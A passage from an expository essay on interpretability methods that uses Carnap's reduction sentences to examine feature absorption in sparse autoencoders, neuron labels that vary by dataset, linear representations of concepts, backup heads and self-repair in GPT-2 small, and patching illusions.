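In a Russian text printed entirely in Cyrillic, no token begins with S. "If a token begins with S, the latent fires" is then true of every latent, for the same reason that Carnap's burnt match counted as soluble. Recall is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. A latent that never fires on the text, as might be the case for a Golden Gate Bridge latent, even satisfies the whole definition, because the set of tokens it fires on and the set of tokens that begin with S are both empty. This problem is easy to notice with the letter S, but it can go unnoticed with a concept such as deception if the test texts contain no deception of the relevant kind.

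We can exclude such cases with a reduction sentence:

> If someone records a latent on a text that contains both S-tokens and other tokens, then the latent stands for "begins with S" on that text if and only if its precision and recall there are both at least 0.9.

The latent passes on the first text and fails on the second, and the Russian text yields no result. Without the words "on that text", the rule would wrongly imply that a latent gets the same result on every suitable text.

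### Why a latent misses the word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested latents for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used public autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, as in "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then chose the latent that best matched the probe's direction.

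No autoencoder had latents that did as well as the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active at a time, and low precision and high recall when many were active.

At layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "begins with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", which the model could spell. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is when it fires, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

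To check that the model used this, Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085. Its removal affected the model's choice of letter far more than removing any other latent. When they removed only the part of it that did not lie along the probe's direction, the effect was no longer significant. So latent 1085 was supplying the information that "short" begins with S. They call this feature absorption, because a more specific latent now carries information that a more general one would otherwise carry.

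The reward for using few latents at a time causes absorption, just as it causes the latents for combinations of a language and a topic. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "begins with S" and (0, 1) the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short". The activation is then (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short".

| Dictionary | Latents | Active for "sand" | Active for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
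| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | the first | both |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | the first | the second |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the absorbing one needs only one latent for "short". It has no disadvantage, because "short" always begins with S, so (0, 1) never occurs alone. If it did, the absorbing dictionary could not rebuild it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When four features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing exactly where both were present.

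That latent still added the correct direction whenever it fired. It stands for "begins with S" if we judge it by what it adds to the activation, but for "begins with S and is not 'short'" if we judge it by when it fires. A researcher who uses both tests for the same word will get a contradiction.

We could instead let several latents represent the concept together. This works well for the letter L, which one autoencoder split between a latent for lowercase and a latent for uppercase. For S, we would have to add latent 1085 and a latent for every other absorbed word, and the definition would become a list of exceptions.

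How much an exception matters again depends on the text. A latent that misses only "short" has a recall of 0.99 on a list of 100 different S-words. In a clothing catalogue where "short" makes up 30 of every 100 S-tokens, its recall is 0.70.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent both has a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other models. The rate was higher when the dictionary was larger and when fewer latents were active.

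They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it leaves out words that several latents absorb together and cases where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the information about the letter to the last token of the prompt, so changes at the word itself have little effect.

Later work has changed the definition. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version in which up to three latents can share in absorbing a word, but each needs a cosine of at least 0.1, which latent 1085 would only just meet. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption grew as autoencoders became larger and sparser. But in one common type of autoencoder with fewer than about 50 active latents, the main latents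 fired on only 9–70% of a letter's words, and no other latent absorbed the rest. Those autoencoders had no latent for the letter, so a main latent's failure to fire on a word is not enough to show absorption.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for almost the opposite case, where one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". When k of these fruits are present, the single latent means k − 1 fewer active latents but loses what is distinctive about each fruit. If α is the size of that distinctive part and λ is the penalty for each active latent, the single latent gives a lower total loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For three fruits and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. In Chanin and colleagues' case nothing is lost, so even a tiny penalty favours absorption. Two studies that report "absorption" may therefore be measuring different things.

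### One neuron and several datasets

Researchers often work in the other direction, starting with a neuron or latent, collecting the inputs that activate it most, and looking for something these have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the last layer of BERT with four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from novels.

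On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to stand for song titles. Its top examples were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the top examples were sentences that began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, and described events. In the novels, the top examples were about characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

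The same was true of other neurons. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from the top of a neuron's range. They did so in only 14% of sets chosen at random, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Annotators also found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, in 82% of sets.

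Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how the activations are arranged. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, and the group will differ between datasets. Some of the patterns were also due to the annotators, who differed greatly in how readily they found patterns.

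They also looked for connections that hold more widely. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. That is still much more than chance would produce, so a few directions seem to have a stable meaning.

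We can restate the original method as a pair of reduction sentences:

> If someone collects the ten Quora questions that activate a neuron most, then the neuron stands for P if and only if the ten share P.
>
> If someone collects the ten Wikipedia sentences that activate a neuron most, then the neuron stands for P if and only if the ten share P.

Like Carnap's ways of measuring a current, the two rules together yield an empirical prediction, that the ten Wikipedia sentences share whatever the ten Quora questions share. Neuron 221 is a counterexample to this. We can avoid the contradiction by using two terms, "stands for P on Quora" and "stands for P on Wikipedia", but then we can no longer use the Quora result to predict the Wikipedia one. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which keeps the single term and checks the prediction.

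### Coffee and coffins

A similar problem affects the labels of latents. Autoencoders for large models have so many latents that researchers usually have another language model write the labels from texts in which each latent fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines such labels for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, using autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer.

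Some descriptions held up well. A latent at layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activity, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A latent at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". With the latent suppressed, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" and avoided "coffin". The label probably suited the texts from which another model wrote it. If those texts did not contain the word "coffin", then "stands for coffee" and "stands for the token 'coff'" fitted them equally well, and "the latent does not fire on 'coffin'" was vacuously true. Only a text that contains the word "coffin" can distinguish the two interpretations.

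> If someone records the latent on a text that mentions coffee but no other words containing "coff", then the latent stands for coffee on that text if and only if it fires on the mentions of coffee.

The latent can satisfy this rule, but the rule doesn't allow us to drop the words "on that text".

Whether a latent fires can also depend on context. A latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". A latent for climate change fired on almost 97% of all tokens. It must therefore have high recall for nearly any common concept, but its precision for climate change can hardly exceed the share of tokens that concern the climate.

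Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their descriptions across the 32 layers. Three were all described as "references to coffee" but fired on different words and had different effects on the output. For the five coffee latents at layer 18, the researchers chose ten terms to suit each description. A latent often responded more to terms chosen for another latent than to its own. These selected examples from one model show that a label can be badly wrong even when it fits the texts it was based on, but they don't show how common such failures are.

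### Concepts as contrasting pairs

A list of S-words leaves open what else the words have in common. Pairs of words give more control. "King" and "queen", for example, share nearly everything except gender, so the difference between their vectors should contain little else. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same, and specifies it by the pairs of outputs that differ only in that respect. For the concept male⇒female, these include (man, woman), (king, queen) and (actor, actress).

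According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions. Park and colleagues distinguish three readings of this. It could mean that the differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes only that concept. They make each reading precise and prove how the three are related.

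A language model turns the text so far into a vector, λ, and it also has a fixed vector, γ, for each possible next word. We calculate a word's score from λ and γ in the same way as an activation's score along a direction. The probability of the word is proportional to e raised to its score. Here is an invented vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Vector γ |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 1) |
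| roi | (0, 1) |
| reine | (1, 2) |

Queen minus king is (1, 1), and so is reine minus roi. This is the measuring direction for male⇒female:

> A direction m is the measuring direction for a concept if and only if, for every pair, the second word's vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of m.

If a concept has no pairs, every direction satisfies this condition vacuously. If it has one pair, the difference within that pair always satisfies it. So the claim that a concept has a measuring direction can be false only if the concept has at least two pairs.

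The name fits because the direction measures how strongly the context favours one word of a pair over the other. For λ = (−1, −1), king scores 0 and queen scores −2. Queen's score minus king's is −2, which is also the dot product of λ and the measuring direction (1, 1). King is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely as queen. The same direction works for every pair, though the result may have to be multiplied by a positive number that depends on the pair.

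### The steering direction

Adding the measuring direction for gender to λ can change the language of the next word as well as its gender. Adding 1.5 × (1, 1) to (−1, −1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and the scores become 0 for king, 1 for queen, 0.5 for roi and 1.5 for reine, so the most likely word is now French. The language changes because the measuring direction for English⇒French, (0, 1), is not at right angles to (1, 1).

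A steering direction for gender should raise the odds of the second word in each gender pair without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues define it by pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that differ in the probabilities for gender but not for any of those other concepts. They prove that its product with the measuring direction for gender must be positive, and its product with the measuring direction for each independent concept must be zero. In the example, (1, 0) meets both conditions. Adding 3 × (1, 0) to (−1, −1) gives (2, −1), and the scores become 0 for king, 1 for queen, −1 for roi and 0 for reine. Queen is now the most likely word, and king is as far ahead of roi as before.

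The measuring and steering directions differ only because we used the ordinary inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Nothing about the model requires this rule. As with a network's activations, we can multiply the word vectors by an invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the context vectors. This changes the angles between words but none of the probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in what representations they treat as the same.

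Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that makes independent concepts come out at right angles, and call it a causal inner product. They prove that it turns each measuring direction into the steering direction for the same concept, provided there are enough independent concepts to span the space. To find one in practice, they assume that a word chosen at random from the vocabulary tells us nothing about one concept by its value for another. Knowing that a word is French, for example, shouldn't tell us its gender. One solution is then the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much the numbers in those vectors vary and how they vary together. For the four words, this gives:

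> Cov(γ) = ¼ × [1 1; 1 2]
>
> Cov(γ)⁻¹ = 4 × [2 −1; −1 1]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) Multiplying the measuring direction (1, 1) by the second matrix gives (4, 0), which points along the steering direction (1, 0). Multiplying (0, 1) by the same matrix gives (−4, 4), which steers from English to French without affecting gender.

This solution is one of many realisations of the conditions. For vectors of d numbers, the conditions leave d numbers in the inner product free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the possibilities. The conditions do still exclude most inner products.

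### What the pairs showed in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. They used 27 concepts, including male⇒female, four pairs of languages, and grammatical concepts such as singular⇒plural. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and male⇒female had 11. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess".

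For each word pair, they calculated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the omitted pair agreed with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the agreement was much better than for random pairs of words. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats). The hypothesis fails for that set of pairs, though it is hard to say whether the concept has no direction or whether "seats" and the other parts have too little in common.

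The French⇒Spanish direction, built only from words and their translations, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male⇒female direction did not. To test steering, the researchers used prompts such as "Long live the", which the model was most likely to continue with "king". As they added more of the male⇒female steering direction, "queen" became the most likely continuation and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. With the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", which fits the concept but isn't the counterpart of "king".

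Most of the independent concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. This was largely true under the ordinary inner product as well in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B the ordinary one did not reflect meaning, while the causal one still did. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. This seems a fair criticism of the angles as evidence, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The criticism does not explain why pairs that were left out agreed with the rest, or why steering worked.

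The definition also has a limited range. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, (man, woman), (king, queen) and (actor, actress) are also pairs of a shorter and a longer word. Adding (husband, wife) rules out that reading, but perhaps not all others. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the method also does not extend naturally to the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the formal account to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal.

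### Whether different examples give the same direction

Suppose two researchers build directions for the same concept from different examples. Each can offer a reduction sentence: "If someone scores an activation along my direction, the concept is present if and only if the score is above zero." Together, these sentences imply that the two scores always fall on the same side of zero. But with the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), the activation (1, −2) scores −1 on the first and 1 on the second. If the researchers found such an activation, they could not both be right about what the concept is.

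We can run a check of this kind even with a single set of pairs. The average of the differences doesn't depend on how we match the words. If we pair king with reine and queen with roi, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, 0), and their average is still (1, 1). But their cosines with the average are 0.95 and 0.71, whereas the differences for the proper pairs both have a cosine of 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the average of these cosines to measure how well one direction represents all the pairs.

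Separate sets of examples do not always give similar directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. For one kind of hint in the prompt, directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.72–0.91 with one another. This is strong agreement, since random directions in these models typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. One dataset's direction was unlike all the others, but it came from layer 3, much earlier than usual, so the difference may be due to the layer rather than the dataset. For different kinds of hint in Gemma-3 12B, three directions had cosines of 0.49–0.82 with one another, and a fourth was unrelated to them.

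However, a high cosine doesn't show that two directions stand for the same concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built directions for 1,036 contrasts from stories. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference, while the median for other contrasts was 0.163. Whether 0.943 is too high for two distinct concepts depends on how closely two directions for warmth agree when they are built from different stories. The study therefore built each direction twice, from separate halves of the stories, and compared the agreement between the two versions with the cosine to the nearest other concept.

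In a speech model, the same comparison barely distinguished some emotions from others. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built directions from recordings of ten speakers, split into two halves. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The corresponding figures for "happy" were 0.60 and 0.59. "Sad" was much more distinct, with a gap of 0.58 between its cosine with itself and its cosine with its nearest neighbour. The size of this gap also separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. When the two halves shared speakers, the directions for different emotions looked more alike, and about a third of that similarity came from the voices.

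Examples can differ even more than this. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares directions obtained from happy sentences with directions obtained from happy images, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examines whether a direction for number carries over between pictures that have nothing else in common. If the direction for "three" worked only for the kind of picture the examples came from, we could say that the model represents three dots or three apples, but not yet that it represents the number three.

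## A head that copies names: definition by intervention

Examples show which inputs activate a part of a network, but not how that part affects the output. To specify its effect, we can ask what the output would be without it. A researcher can test this by running a language model again on the same sentence with the part removed. No such test is possible for Carnap's burnt match, which can no longer be put in water.

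The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences. The average margin is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

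### How the name reaches the output

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies the activation at each token by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the activation at the current token. If a head puts most of its weight on "Mary", and its matrix preserves the identity of the word, it adds information identifying "Mary" to the activation the model uses to predict the next word.

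Wang and colleagues found three heads that do this and called them name movers. At the end of the sentence, they give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general. When the researchers simulated a name mover that attended only to one name, that name was among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other heads detect that "John" has occurred before and make the name movers attend less to it. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of "Mary". The whole circuit (a set of parts that together perform a task) has 26 heads.

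A natural specification of what a name mover does is:

> A head carries the name in a run if and only if removing the head's output would change the model's answer.

This counterfactual also applies to runs that nobody has interfered with, and we can check it by repeating the run with the head's output removed. But "removed" can mean several things. Setting the output to zero may disturb later parts of the network that rely on its average value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced it with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The head then still outputs something typical of a name, but no longer indicates which name. A third option, called patching, is to insert the output from a different run.

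### Removing a head that has a backup

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. So by the definition above, the name movers do not carry the name even as a group. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, made up most of the loss by writing the name themselves. Before the removal, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mostly to "John".

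Suppose that a head adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and that its backup adds nothing while the head is working but adds 2.5 when the head is removed. Removing the head then lowers the score by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A researcher who measures the head's importance by this drop will count only a sixth of what it contributes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call such compensation self-repair. They measure it as the change in the score minus the change in the head's own contribution, which here is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. In several families of models, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

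Some of this repair doesn't involve any other head. The model divides the activation by a number proportional to its length before calculating the final scores. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word has a score of 20, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing it enlarges everything else by 2%. The remaining 19.5 becomes 19.89, so the score falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect.

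Backups can't all come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

Self-repair also makes the backups hard to find, because removing a backup has little effect while the name movers are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that measures heads one at a time in the intact model. They instead remove each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and measure how much its effect grows. Given one known backup and one other head, this method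 ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

One could also repair the definition by not letting the backups respond:

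> A head carries the name in a run if and only if removing the head's output, while keeping the output of every later part as it was, would lower the name's score.

In the example, the score now falls by the full 3. But this definition excludes the heads that notice the repeated "John", because they work only by changing what the name movers do. It suits the last step of the circuit, but the earlier steps need a definition that lets later heads respond.

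### Backup or counterweight

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when another part fails. But an effect of 0.5 could also come from a second head that always pushes against the first:

| | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before the removal | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, after the removal | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Counterweight, before the removal | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
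| Counterweight, after the removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first head lowers the total by 0.5 in both cases. We can tell the cases apart by halving the head's output instead. If the backup switches on only when the first head is removed entirely, the total falls from 3 to 1.5. If the counterweight responds in proportion, its output also halves, to −1.25, and the total falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

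Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values for a true statement to their values for the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of other parts at each step. For 68 of the 81 parts tested, the contribution changed steadily and roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a part that switches on should stay level and then rise. Of those 68 parts, 52 were counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect showed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already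 present.

This simple rule explains a lot, and it fits an earlier finding by McGrath and colleagues that late layers lower the score of whichever word is ahead. Such a layer will lower the score less when the leading word loses support. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 parts because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The straight lines also hold only within the normal range of activations.

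*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms. Its experiment removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from another model, Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not produce this increase, so the backups must have been responding to the removal by some less direct route.

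### A patch that works by another route

Removing a part can make it look less important than it is, and patching can make it look more important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the effect of patching with patches along a single direction. Such a patch replaces an activation's score along the direction with its score from another run, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

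Their toy network turns its input, x, into three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x again. So the third number carries the input to the output. The first also contains a copy of the input, but nothing reads it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. With an input of 1 the three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). These are the results of patching from the second run into the first:

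| Patch | Three numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The score along (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two numbers, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. The patch raises the first run's score to 5 by adding 2 to each of these numbers. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if (1, 1, 0) carried the input. But the first number, which accounts for the difference in score between the runs, does not affect the output. The patch changed the output only through the second number, which is the same in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the patch activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

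They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The name movers depend on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal among the 3,072 neurons in the middle of layer 8. Only 768 numbers leave this group of neurons, so most directions within it have no effect on anything later. They used distributed alignment search to find the direction with the strongest effect, then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. They did the same for a direction in the main stream of activations, which carries the results of all earlier layers:

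| What the patch replaced | Fall in margin, layer 8 neurons | Fall in margin, main stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the main stream, "disconnected" means that the part has no direct effect on where the name movers attend. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The direction in the main stream passes every test. The direction in the neurons loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing all the neurons' values slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

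### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. They object that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and with this vector the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5.

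That result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and if we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch produces 5. Wu and colleagues say in a note that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling removes the loss. Their broader point still holds. The part of (1, 1, 0) that affects the output points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so the illusory direction also passes the test after rescaling. The test can't distinguish the two directions with only one output, but it can distinguish more in GPT-2, where the layer outputs 768 numbers.

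Wu and colleagues also note that the direction among the neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, its margin over the other name falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts usually contribute to an answer, so a part matters if intervening on it removes half the margin, even if that alone can't change the answer.

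Makelov and colleagues report similar illusions for facts, with patches that make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that each of those directions came from a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other fact's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentences.

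The −8% result seems to be better evidence against the direction in layer 8 than the disputed test. If these neurons passed on the order of the names, replacing all their values with those from a sentence in the opposite order should have pushed the model towards the wrong name. This is not conclusive, because two sets of neurons could carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

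### Activations that never occur

Every real input to the toy network produces numbers of the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) can occur only through an intervention. Interventions often produce activations outside the normal range, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Many of these activations are harmless because what is unusual about them has no effect on later layers, but others activate hidden pathways.

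In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. The added pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions relied on them. The distance between a patched activation and normal ones did not reveal the pathways. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", the patched activations in interventions that succeeded through an added pathway tended to be closer to normal ones than those in the others.

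Their own method instead repeats the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. A refined version helped in some of the models.

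Distributed alignment search was especially prone to the problem. In models with hidden pathways that moved individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. These percentages don't measure how often such pathways exist in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in one experiment on singular and plural verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Both figures exclude any pathways that keep every neuron in range.

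### How far the comparison with masks and mimics goes

Self-repair resembles a mask, like the packing that keeps the fragile glass from breaking when someone strikes it. The name mover writes the name, but removing it hardly changes the score. The patching illusion resembles a mimic, like the styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would end up broken if struck. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the output as if that direction carried the input, though it doesn't. These papers do not make either comparison themselves.

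However, the backup heads are part of the model, while the packing is not part of the glass. The backups hide a head's contribution if our claim is about that head, but they hide nothing if our claim is about the whole model, which really can do without the head. To measure what the head alone contributes, researchers can hold the backups at their earlier outputs, which is like unpacking the glass.

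The comparison with mimics has a different weakness. The man who hates styrofoam would tear up the dish no matter who struck it, but in the toy network the patch itself creates the unusual activation. Patching along (1, 1, 0) does change the output to 5, so a definition that mentions only the effect of a patch will count this direction, even though it plays no role in unpatched runs. To describe the model's own computation, a definition must also require that the activation could occur in a normal run.

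### One run and the average

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims in interpretability must match their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, on which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below:

| Rung | A claim about the name movers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | They attend more to "Mary" when they write it more strongly. | Records of normal runs |
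| Intervention | Removing them lowers the margin by 5% on average. | Removal in many runs |
| Counterfactual | In this run, the model would still have answered "Mary" without them. | The same run, with and without them |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest a higher rung than the method supports. For example, researchers might patch some heads, see the output change on average, and report that they have found "the circuit". The patch shows that changing those heads is enough to change the output, but not that the model needs them or that there is no other route. Joshi and colleagues add that such wording may just be a convention of the field.

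An average effect can differ greatly from the effect in any one run. If removing a head lowers the margin by 2 in half the runs and raises it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though removing the head changes the margin in every run. Rushing and Nanda found variation from token to token, which suggests that this problem arises in practice.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions, which seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network. The scores depend only on the weights and the text, so someone who has both can repeat the run with the head removed and see what would have happened. But there is more than one way to specify the counterfactual. In the example with the backup, the score would have fallen by 0.5 if the later heads' outputs had changed in response, and by 3 if their outputs had been held fixed.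 Both statements are true, so a claim about what the head does in that run has to specify what stays fixed and what replaces the head's output.

Even if we knew everything about one run, we wouldn't know what the model does with other sentences. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, in which only one name occurred twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name too ("Mary had a good day"), the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

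## Truth and belief: concepts fixed by constraints

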